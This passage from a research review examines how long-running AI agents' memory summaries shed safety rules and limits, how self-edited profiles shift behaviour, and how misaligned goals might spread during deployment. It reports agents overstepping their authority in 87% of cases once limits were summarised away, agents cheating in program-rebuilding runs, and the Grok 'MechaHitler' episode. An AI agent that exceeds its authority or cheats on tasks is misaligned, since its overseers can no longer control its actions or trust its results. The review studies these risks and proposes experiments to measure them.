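Safety rules disappeared quickly in a harsher test. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly compress the instruction files of 20 real agents. It kept 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five. But each round halved the text, so the fifth version was only about 3% as long as the original. A memory that stays the same length should lose rules more slowly. When a program instead copied the rules word for word and compressed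 the rest, 96% of them survived all five rounds.

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never overstepped their authority when they had the full record or a summary that kept their limits. When the summary left the limits out, they overstepped in 87% of cases, though the researchers had picked settings where violations were likely. In Salle and colleagues' program-rebuilding runs, the agents that cheated began before the first summary, so losing the rules in a summary can't be why they started.

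These results make it more plausible that the migration note would keep its goal but lose its limit. "Finish the migration" describes work to do, and the half-filled database is a constant reminder of it. Summaries tend to drop limits like "unless the client cancels it".

### Agents that edit their own identity

Some agents can revise a file that describes who they are. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in a simulated desert where they needed water to survive. Each agent had a permanent profile listing its values, moral limits and goals, and a copy that it could revise once it had collected enough important memories.

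Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits to their profiles. Of these, 27 were about self-deception (for example, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy"). The instructions never mentioned self-deception, so this is the closest thing to an example of an aim emerging from reflection. But the researchers defined the category only after reading the results. They also prompted the agents to compare their original and current selves, which encourages this kind of admission.

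Few of the agents revised their profiles often enough to form a chain. One revised its profile five times in a single run, but in a separate test only eight of 75 profiles changed, once each. The agents also saw their original profiles at every reflection, which a rewritten summary normally doesn't include. As Ng and colleagues stress, a changed profile doesn't show that the agent behaves differently.

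Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, did measure behaviour. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini started with a self-description that emphasised caution. Tallam replaced it with one that emphasised quick decisions, let the agent collect memories, and then restored the original. Another model rated the agent's answers to five tasks for decisiveness. The rating was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 with the new one and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

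(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The memories apparently preserved a manner that the description no longer specified. But the agent's users had repeatedly shown that they preferred speed and confidence while it was collecting those memories. Tallam didn't test an agent that met the same users under the original description, so this one may simply have remembered what its users liked.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) presents a longer test, spanning 10 to 50 sessions, but it measures whether a model keeps up with its users' changing beliefs and does not test the agent's own goals.

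To track a goal directly, researchers could put the migration note in several agents' memories, give the agents unrelated work and have them rewrite their whole memory after each of 50 sessions. They could then tell the agents that priorities had changed and see which ones stopped the migration. Comparing these agents with others that had kept the original note would separate the effect of rewriting the note from the effect of reading it.

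### Memory against training and fresh instructions

People who expect memory to carry goals forward point out that companies will want agents that learn on the job. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) argues that such agents will accumulate new beliefs and behaviours, which may change the goals they effectively pursue. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* adds that long-term goals tend to persist, so a model that has them could pass them to other models.

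Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that the spread of harmful goals during use is the most plausible near-term way for AI systems to become consistently hostile to their developers' aims. A model might adopt such a goal only on rare inputs that tests before release don't cover, and the goal could then spread through memory and other channels. The essay's example is xAI's Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. This shows a strange trait spreading during use, but it isn't evidence that a goal survives repeated rewriting.

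Sceptics expect trained dispositions to outweigh the effects of memory. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that selection among text memories during use will probably be weaker and more benign than selection in reinforcement learning, so memory is very unlikely to give a model power-seeking values if training didn't. The commenter allows that this argument is weaker if developers worked hard to prevent scheming (the covert pursuit of harmful goals) during training but did nothing about it afterwards.

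The chain experiments give the sceptics some support, because the end of a chain often depends more on the model than on the starting text. But the sceptics' argument is mainly about ambitious, harmful values. The migration note is much more modest, and a model that doesn't seek power could keep it simply because assistants finish tasks.

Fresh instructions could also override old notes. In *RECAP* (2026), the agent keeps its original task prompt word for word beside each new summary, so the task itself is never rewritten. In the test where Menon and colleagues reversed the goal, most models followed the new system prompt despite their own record.

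But an instruction can only override a note on the points the instruction covers. Dabas and colleagues let the agents choose the critical settings themselves, and irrelevant habits influenced the choice. The migration note would probably have the most influence on a day when nobody had told the agent the current priorities.
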